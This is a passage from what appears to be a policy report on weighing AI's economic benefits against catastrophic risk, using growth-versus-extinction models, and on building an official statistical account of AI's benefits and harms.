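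When an agency declines to estimate a benefit, readers tend to treat the missing number as zero. In the mercury case described earlier, EPA discussed memory loss, heart disease and harm to wildlife at length without putting a dollar value on any of them, and Masur and Posner argue that the omission was fatal to the rule. Leaving aside the benefits of reducing soot, the rule would have covered its cost if reducing those harms was worth about $31 a year to each American. A court could have discussed whether that figure was reasonable.

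Masur and Posner studied every major federal rule from 2010 to 2013 and concluded that in most cases agencies could have put a value on at least some of the benefits they left out. They suspect that agencies avoid doing so because companies will attack an uncertain figure, and because a rule that fails its own analysis is embarrassing and open to challenge in court. They argue that unquantified benefits should not count as zero, and that agencies should make a reasonable guess, plan in advance how to check it, and revise it as evidence arrives. For AI rules, the same approach has to apply to the benefits of AI that a rule would prevent, since leaving them out also counts them as zero.

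A regulator could check a delay for security work this way. Suppose officials guess that theft of a model accounts for one percentage point of the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Hired testers steal the model in eight of ten attempts before the delay and in three of ten afterwards. If the risk of theft falls in proportion, the chance of disaster falls by about 0.6 points, just over the 0.56 needed to cover the delay's cost. If theft accounts for only half a point, the chance falls by about 0.3 points, which isn't enough. The testers can measure the fall in successful thefts, but the decision in this example depends on the starting figure, which is still a guess.

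## Faster growth against a small chance of catastrophe

The break-even examples so far assumed a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm. If AI killed everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, the loss at the HHS value of a statistical life (VSL) would be $4,800 trillion. Lowering the chance of that by even one in a million would nearly cover the cost of a one-month delay. Some people conclude that the size of AI's benefits hardly matters. Others reply that AI could make people so much richer, and cure so many diseases, that delay is the greater harm. Both claims can be tested with models that combine growth and survival.

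### What a year of life is worth

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose AI raises growth in consumption to 10% a year but brings a small yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should use it for another year as long as

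Yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption

At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% chance, the loss is 12%, more than the gain, and society should shut the AI down at once. The number of future years doesn't appear in the calculation because extinction and higher consumption would both affect all of them.

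Even at a 1% risk, society should eventually stop, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2.

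If γ is 1, well-being keeps rising with consumption, though ever more slowly. If γ is 2, it has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, where death counts as zero and a year at today's consumption counts as 6, a year's well-being is then

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises well-being from 6 to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. At 10% growth, that takes four and a half years.

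| γ | Consumption at which to stop | Years of AI growth | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up".

### The largest risk worth accepting

To avoid guessing the risk, Jones also calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction that society should accept in return for AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Each future year counts for 2% less than the one before, 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for deaths. If γ is 2, total well-being over all future years is

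7 / discount rate − 1 / (discount rate + growth rate)

Without AI, total discounted utility is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

If AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, the total rises to 458, and the acceptable risk becomes 29%.

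| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Extra consumption loses value as people get more of it, at a rate set by γ. Extra years of life do not lose value in this way, and years of life are also what people would lose to extinction. So the claim that benefits hardly matter is roughly right for wealth if γ is 2 or more, but wrong for longer lives. In Jones's model, however, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 10%.

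Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far stricter. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and 45% if γ is 1. They are stricter largely because of how they value life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to survive, which would put that minimum at around a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. If the minimum were about $3,000, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, and their formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 16%.

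### Waiting for a lower risk

These cutoffs compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk falls, and his numbers can be used to calculate the longest worthwhile delay. Suppose γ is 2, the risk is 4% today, and safety research could halve it. Using AI now beats never using it, because 96% of 341.7 is 328. But waiting for the risk to fall to 2% is better still if it takes less than about 19 years. If AI would also halve the death rate, the longest worthwhile wait is a little over three years, because people whom AI would have saved die during the delay.

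The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (effective altruists) adds pauses to Jones's model. It was corrected in August 2025 because an error in the original code had hidden cases in which it is best to pause.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues against long delays. It counts only people who are already alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If success gave someone 400 more years of life instead of 40, even a 90% risk of death would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.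 Bostrom's argument depends on AI adding many years to most people's lives, and nobody has evidence of gains that large.

A limit on research may also buy less time than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how much later AI reaches a given level of capability when a smaller share of resources goes to research. Suppose those resources triple every year and quadrupling them doubles the speed of progress. If AI would reach the level in t years at full speed, halving the research share postpones it to year s, where

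3^(s/2) − 1 = √2 × (3^(t/2) − 1)

A level that would have taken two years to reach then takes 2.44 years, a delay of about five months. Growth in resources soon makes up for the smaller share.

### Learning about harms before everyone adopts

In Jones's model, nobody learns anything about the danger over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that industries can adopt one at a time while society learns whether it is dangerous. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%. If the disaster happens, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up, and the yearly damage is one to five times their output.

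Society should adopt the new technology first in the least dangerous industries. If it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous gains to come. But when the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

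The delays are long partly because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old, so waiting early on sacrifices no output. If it were already 30% more productive, the same formula would have the safest industries adopt it immediately. The example also assumes that the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, but companies may invest less if they expect restrictions. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn about the harms, which would favour trials in a few industries.

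### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of income each year. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

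That is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only part of it. Jones assumes that money can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Over 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

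The 15.8% figure does not fit his VSL arithmetic. Cutting the risk by 0.33 points is worth $33,000 a person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. This is probably because the March 2025 version of the model measures income per decade but the value of a life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of a life tenfold. With matching units, each result applies to a risk ten times as large, so spending 15.8% of GDP would make sense at a 10% risk and 8.3% at a 5% risk. At a 1% risk, the best level of spending would be zero.

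Much smaller sums are easier to justify. Spending $10 billion comes to about $29 per American, which is worth it if the spending cuts everyone's risk of death by three in a million. Shulman and Thornley argue on similar grounds in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

### When extreme losses swamp the sum

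These models use a single probability for a single disaster. An agency would face a range of possible disasters, and the total expected harm could come mostly from the least likely ones. For example, if each disaster were a tenth as likely as the one before but did 20 times as much harm, it would add twice as much to the total.

| Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
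| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | 0.1% | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| $400 trillion | 0.01% | $40 billion | $70 billion |
| $8,000 trillion | 0.001% | $80 billion | $150 billion |

Each row adds more than the one above it, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. The chatbot survey had the same problem, because its mean kept rising as the highest offer increased.

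Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a general result that he called the dismal theorem. Extreme disasters are rare, so people have little data on how likely they are. When an analyst accounts for that uncertainty, the probability of a disaster can fall more slowly than its harm grows as disasters get more severe. There is then no upper limit on how much consumption society should give up today to secure a little more in the future.

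An analyst can make the answer finite by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. Weitzman derived the floor from the value of avoiding catastrophe. If relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption when that value is 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. Nobody knows the right value for a whole civilisation. Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, including strong aversion to risk.

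Jones's models avoid the problem by counting death as zero, which limits the loss to the well-being people would otherwise have had. Similarly, an agency that counted only Americans alive today could cap the loss in the last row of the table at $4,800 trillion, which would reduce the expected loss to $48 billion. Counting foreigners or future generations would raise the cap.

### People who never accepted the gamble

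In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. In his spending model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, though the mismatch in units affects both numbers.

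Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the welfare of distant generations, because that could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a further difficulty, that expecting extinction gives people a reason to discount the future. At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, a benefit 30 years away is worth 45% less than it would be otherwise, so investments in long-term safety look less attractive.

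Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an agency that counted only their lives would leave out about 96% of those at risk. People also differ in how much risk they should accept. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. People abroad who got none of the growth would have no reason to accept any risk. EPA's test of whether the winners could in principle compensate the losers does not help here, because extinction would leave no one to give or receive compensation.

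The people who decide may also be unusually willing to gamble, and Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably choose for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains how competition adds to the problem. Suppose two companies are racing, deployment costs $1 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each company $100 billion. Someone weighing both companies' losses would deploy only if success was worth at least $23 billion, but a company that ignored its rival's losses would deploy at $12 billion. In that paper's model, the developers most worried about a rival's weaker safety have the strongest incentive to race.

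Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### Estimates and assumptions

| Input | What an agency could publish |
|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | An estimate with a range, from the evidence behind the VSL |
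| Growth and death rates without AI | A forecast from official statistics |
| AI's effect on death rates | Estimates for particular uses, from medical trials and crash data |
| γ | A range, because studies of ordinary choices disagree and do not cover 55-fold gains in consumption |
| Growth from far more capable AI | An assumption |
| Chance of extinction, and how much spending lowers it | An assumption, with expert opinions beside it |
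| Weight given to foreigners and future generations | A choice that elected officials should make openly |

Expert opinion on the chance of extinction is a weak substitute for evidence. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. An agency could still publish the largest acceptable risk for several values of γ and several death rates, and let readers compare it with their own estimate of the actual risk. Better evidence about whether AI lowers death rates would improve that calculation more than another growth forecast would. At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%.

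## What an official account of AI's benefits and harms would contain

A government that wanted these estimates every year, instead of starting again for each rule, would need a regular place to publish them. Statistical offices already have one, the satellite account, whose tables can use broader or more detailed definitions than GDP does.

### Precedents

BEA's account of household production puts a money value on unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare. BEA multiplies the hours people report in time-use surveys by what a domestic worker earns. Including the result would have raised GDP by 26% in 2010. This method is a poor way to measure the benefits of chatbots because it values hours rather than results. If a household spends two hours on paperwork at $15 an hour, BEA records $30 of production. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, BEA records $15, even though the household finishes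 the same paperwork and saves an hour.

GDP includes one large service that nobody sells, the housing that homeowners provide for themselves. When a family rents a house for $24,000 a year, the rent counts as output. If the family buys the house, the rent stops, and without an adjustment GDP would fall although the family lives as before. Statisticians avoid this by estimating what the house would rent for and adding that figure, called imputed rent. They revise the method as data improve. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is changing its estimates in 2026 to use rents that a model predicts from each home's features.

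Imputed rent is a precedent for including a free service in the accounts, but not for adding consumer surplus. Statisticians use the market price, so if a home would rent for $24,000, they record $24,000, even if its owner would pay $36,000 rather than move. The nearest market price for a chatbot is a $20 monthly subscription. Applying that price to each of the 115 million users in the March 2026 survey gives about $28 billion a year, a sixth of the estimated surplus. Even that price is probably too high for the free version, since most users choose it over paying $20.

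### What the new international standard changes

Countries calculate GDP under a shared rulebook, the System of National Accounts. A United Nations council adopted the latest edition, the *System of National Accounts 2025*, in June 2025. A draft of the new edition's chapter on digital products, *Digitalisation*, sets out three changes that matter for AI.

Statisticians would treat AI systems as a special kind of software, and the draft encourages them to report AI separately within the software total. They would also count data as an asset if a company uses it in production for more than a year, and would usually value it at what it cost to produce. A company that spends $5 million collecting and organising text to train several models would add $5 million to investment.

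The third change concerns free services. Under the draft, a user who lets a platform collect data has not produced anything, so the main accounts record no exchange. This conflicts with the barter method of Nakamura and colleagues, which treats the user's data or attention as payment. The draft does allow an extended account, a supplement in which statisticians may change the usual definitions and count free platform services as household consumption. It distinguishes this from a thematic account, which only adds detail on items already in the main accounts.

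The UK has chosen the narrower kind of account. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, describes a planned AI account that follows the core principles of the national accounts. It will therefore measure AI's contribution to UK output, but not what free chatbots are worth to their users. ONS has identified the products that count as AI-related, and it lists unsolved problems such as which country owns an AI asset. The UK still calculates GDP under the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, which does not mention AI explicitly.

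The OECD published a handbook in November 2023 on digital supply and use tables, which show who makes each digital product and who buys it. A similar table for AI would show how much computing goes to households and how much to firms. Nobody has figures for that split, and estimates of what data centres add to GDP depend on it.

### What the United States started and stopped

In July 2024, BEA announced the end of its satellite account of the digital economy. The last edition listed on its *Digital Economy* page covers 2017 to 2022. BEA's *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists other cuts and delays that bear on AI. The bureau dropped its tables of software investment and prices, and later a table of how much computers and software add to growth. It delayed its health care account, which sorts medical spending by illness, and in March 2025 it discontinued its statistics on economic well-being.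 It also dropped the table that listed every imputed figure in the national accounts, the kind of table readers of an AI account would most need.

According to the American Statistical Association, the Bureau of Economic Analysis left its usual tax-return data out of the 2025 annual update because it could not afford to buy them from the Internal Revenue Service.

BEA has nevertheless released the experimental statistics that Arora promised on the size of the American AI economy. It now calls this the "SI economy", after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The new statistics could become one part of a wider account, but they measure what the industry produces. A user's gain or a fraud victim's loss would need separate lines.

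### A sample ledger

The ledger below compares the United States in 2026 with a year in which nobody could use generative AI or driverless taxis. "Moderate" evidence comes from records of real behaviour with a known weakness. "Weak" evidence comes from survey answers or a model. "Guess" means the most important number is an assumption.

| Line | Best available method | Evidence | Range for the year |
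|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI to people outside work | Survey of what users would accept to give it up | Weak | $45 billion to $446 billion |
| Extra output at work | Share of workers using AI × gain per worker, checked against industry data | Weak | $0 to $195 billion |
| Health and safety gains | Crashes or deaths avoided × official values | Moderate, but only for driverless taxis | $8 million to $16 million |
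| Harms that users overlook | Repeat the survey after time without AI | Guess | $0 to $62 billion |
| Harms to others | Count of cases × loss per case | Guess | $0.2 billion to $11 billion |
| Public costs | Government budgets | Guess, until someone adds them up | $0.1 billion to $1.3 billion |
| AI companies' profits or losses on consumer services | Company accounts | None | Not estimated |

The first line starts from the March 2026 survey, whose total is $90 billion if the highest offer is $200 and $446 billion if it is $2,000. Almost half of respondents use AI for work, but the survey did not measure how much of their valuation came from work use. The low figure assumes half did, and the high figure assumes none did.

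The low end of the second line reflects the industry data through 2024, in which CSIS found no effect of AI. The high end is the earlier calculation, in which 13% of workers use AI daily and each produces 5% more. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, while only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. Both figures could be right, since large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, and some workers use it without their employer's involvement. If all 41% produced 5% more, output would be about $615 billion higher. Occasional users probably gain much less than 5%, so the ledger uses the daily figure.

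The safety estimate is based on Waymo's driverless taxis. At half a million rides a week and an assumed six miles a ride, they would drive 156 million miles a year. Each million miles avoids about $105,000 of injuries if Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and about half that if they have 40% fewer. This is the best-supported line in the ledger but also the smallest, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the first line. Medical uses could be worth far more. If AI prevented one in every thousand American deaths, it would save about 3,000 lives, worth $42 billion, but there are no national data on whether it does.

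The high figure for harms that users overlook is based on Facebook users, who wanted 14% less money to leave the site after four weeks away from it. The figure could be far too low, because if chatbots were like TikTok among students, the correction would be larger than the first line of the account.

The line for harms to others covers internet crime, displaced workers and new electricity costs. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, and the range assumes that AI was responsible for 1% to 20% of a similar amount. The high end also includes 100,000 displaced workers who lose $70,000 each and 20 million households that each pay $20 more for electricity. The counts of workers and households do not come from data. The line leaves out losses of privacy, skills and trust, and any chance of a catastrophe.

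The estimate of public costs assumes that governments spend $100 million to $1 billion a year overseeing AI. A long-standing White House rule for judging federal spending adds 25 cents to the cost of every dollar of tax, because taxes discourage some work and investment. This brings the total to between $125 million and $1.25 billion a year.

Most discussions of consumer benefits omit the ledger's last line, the losses that investors cover. When a company spends $8 a month on computing for a free user and earns $2 from advertising, its investors pay the other $6. If the user values the chatbot at $30 a month, society gains $24 after subtracting that loss. Agencies cannot yet subtract these losses because companies' accounts rarely separate consumer services from business ones.

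### Why the lines cannot simply be added

A translator uses a chatbot to take on an extra $100 job each month in the same working hours. The chatbot also helps at home, which the translator values at $15 a month. In a survey, the translator says it would take $115 a month to give up AI. GDP already includes the $100 fee, so adding the survey answer to the gain in output counts the fee twice and gives $215 instead of $115.

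A survey could fix this by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI only outside work. The translator would say $15, and adding the $100 of extra output gives the correct total of $115. But this question would miss leisure that people gain by saving time at work. An employee who finishes an hour earlier each week and goes home gains about $88 of leisure a month at the HHS rate, which would not appear in GDP or in an answer about home use. The agency needs a separate question on what people do with time they save at work.

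Lower prices could also lead an agency to count the same gain twice. Suppose an accountant uses AI to save $50 of labour on each tax return, cuts the price by $30 and keeps the other $20. The gain is $50, but an agency that added the customer's lower bill to the firm's saving would count $80. This is a practical risk because BEA's early models link heavier use of AI with both lower prices and higher productivity, according to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The ledger should have no separate line for cheaper goods, because real output already includes that benefit if the price index is accurate.

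The agency should also avoid counting harms twice. Users' valuations already allow for the drawbacks they notice, so the agency should subtract only the remaining harms. When a displaced worker collects $5,500 in unemployment benefits, the payment transfers money from taxpayers to the worker. The account already includes the worker's lost earnings before benefits, so adding the payment as a public cost would count the same loss twice.

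Surplus and GDP measure different things even when they don't overlap. Suppose someone used to buy a $100 reference book every year and would have paid $300 for it. A free chatbot now does the job equally well, and the publisher has closed. The reader spends the $100 on shoes worth $100 to them. GDP is unchanged, and a survey finds that the reader would want $300 to give up the chatbot. Adding the change in GDP to the survey figure gives a gain of $300, but the reader has gained only the shoes, which are worth $100. The sum is $200 too high because nobody measured the reader's surplus on the book before it disappeared.

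GDP also rises when people work more. If an employee works two extra hours at $30 an hour, output rises by $60, but the employee gives up leisure worth $40.54. The output line should include only what firms produce beyond the value of the extra labour and equipment they use. Building data centres also adds to GDP, but it does not belong in the benefits column because it uses up resources this year and any benefit comes later.

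### Data the agency would need

AI companies hold the most useful records. A statistical office would need monthly counts of users and sessions, with free use separated from paid and personal accounts from business ones, but not anyone's conversations. American law already requires companies to answer the economic census and punishes officials who leak individual replies. Congress could similarly require large AI providers to report their counts, and the office would publish only national totals so that no company could work out a rival's share.

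Agencies would need to protect the definition of a user as carefully as the data. If a company began to count everyone who saw an AI summary above its search results, the reported number of users could rise from 115 million to 200 million. At the same average valuation, the estimated surplus would grow by about $126 billion, even though no one had gained anything.

The agency would also need regular surveys in which some people actually give up AI for money. It could survey 9,000 users, split them evenly among nine offers from $1 to $2,000, and carry out the choices of one person in 100. Even if all 90 accepted, the payments would total less than $40,000. With 1,000 people seeing each offer, the agency would know the share who refused a high offer to within about two percentage points, compared with four in the March 2026 survey. Checking that people stay away from AI would cost more than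 paying them.

Usage records would make harm reports more informative. If users sent a regulator 1,200 reports of dangerous medical advice, the regulator couldn't tell whether that was a lot without knowing how many health conversations took place. If there were 600 million, the rate would be two reports per million, which the regulator could track from year to year. But statistical agencies promise not to pass companies' replies to regulators, so they could supply the national total but not the figures needed to calculate each company's rate. A regulator that wanted company rates would have to collect the data itself, and companies would have more reason to dispute the results.

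The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would provide some of the data for such an account, though Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young wrote it as a bill about jobs. It would require the Labor Department to survey employers every month about openings, hiring and departures, and to survey households regularly about how they spend their time. The department would also follow groups of people for years to track their earnings and training, starting a new group every ten years. The Census Bureau would ask businesses how they use AI and how it affects hiring, and publish the answers each quarter. The Labor and Commerce departments would combine the results in an annual report.

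Much of this work already exists in some form. Census has added AI questions to two business surveys, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun to allow for AI in its job projections, according to a letter on Capitol Releases. The bill's main contribution may be legal protection for labour surveys. Senator Kelly's office (2026) points out that no law expressly authorises some of the government's most important ones, which leaves them vulnerable. The bill would authorise whatever funding is needed, but Congress would still have to provide it each year.

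The new data would improve the account's estimate of output at work and its count of displaced workers. They would not cover free use at home, companies' records or harms to users. The time-use survey would have to measure the use of digital tools in the workplace. A few more questions about AI at home would make the survey much more useful, because most of the benefit at home is saved time.

A second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, would collect workforce data from companies that develop or use AI, but only if they volunteer it. The American Action Forum notes that agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The volunteered data would probably make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. For example, if 40 of 100 firms cut their staff by 10% because of AI and the other 60 cut nobody, the average cut is 4%. If only ten of the 40 and 50 of the 60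 send in data, the reported average is 1.7%.

### Protecting the account

In 1994 BEA published a satellite account estimating how much mining and drilling were depleting US mineral wealth. Members of Congress from coal states objected, and Congress stopped the work until outside experts had reviewed it. The panel, which Nordhaus chaired, recommended in 1999 that BEA resume. An AI account would face similar political pressure from companies that dislike its estimates of harm, and perhaps from an administration that wants the benefits to look large.

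Revisions would be a particular political danger for an official AI account, because they would be far larger than those to job figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after the bureau sharply cut its estimates of recent job growth. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because employers reply late. McEntarfer now supports the AI DATA Act, and in *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact* she says the country spends "virtually nothing" on measuring AI's impact on workers and the economy.

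The agency can protect its account in some simple ways. It can fix release dates a year ahead and announce changes of method before it knows how they affect the results. When it changes a method, it should recalculate earlier years too. Otherwise, raising the highest survey offer from $400 to $500 would look like growth in the value of AI. It should publish its code and its survey answers, without names, so that critics can redo the calculations with their own assumptions. Companies should be legally required to provide data, because a company that shares it voluntarily can stop when it dislikes the results.

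An outside panel could check the methods, but in early 2025 the Commerce Department disbanded the committee of economists who advised its statistical agencies. A new panel would need members without a financial interest in AI, who may be hard to find because many leading researchers advise AI companies or have founded their own.

Quality matters as much as independence. ONS acknowledges that what it calls high-profile problems with several of its key statistics have affected its reputation. An office in that position could reasonably delay an experimental AI account until its employment and GDP figures are reliable again.

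### The case against an official figure

Simon Kuznets, who developed the first official American estimates of national income, warned Congress in 1934 that such estimates could not measure the nation's welfare, but politicians have used GDP to do so ever since. An official figure for AI's net benefit would probably be more misleading, because the evidence behind it is much weaker.

In the sample ledger, combining the lowest benefits with the highest harms and costs gives a net loss of about $29 billion, and the opposite combination gives a net gain of about $640 billion. The midpoint is a gain of about $306 billion, but that figure mostly reflects which survey offers the agency chose to include. If the agency published it, lobbyists would quote it against every safety rule, even those that would not reduce the benefits. The figure would also lean towards benefits, because people can put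 a dollar value on their use of a chatbot but not on a loss of trust or a small chance of catastrophe.

Supporters of an official account can reply that weak numbers will enter the debate even if agencies refuse to publish. The $172 billion estimate already circulates without the alternatives. CSIS adds that better statistics are an inexpensive safeguard, since a mistaken productivity forecast could add trillions of dollars to federal borrowing. That argument supports better data on jobs and output, but not a net total, which no budget forecast needs.

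The objection rules out a single figure but not the ledger. An agency could publish each line with its range and evidence grade, print "not estimated" in the table itself instead of in a footnote, and decline to add the lines up. Journalists would add them up anyway, and the agency could respond with the full range instead of a midpoint. A regulator considering a particular rule would seldom need the total, because a rule that delays one kind of model, for example, affects only a few lines.
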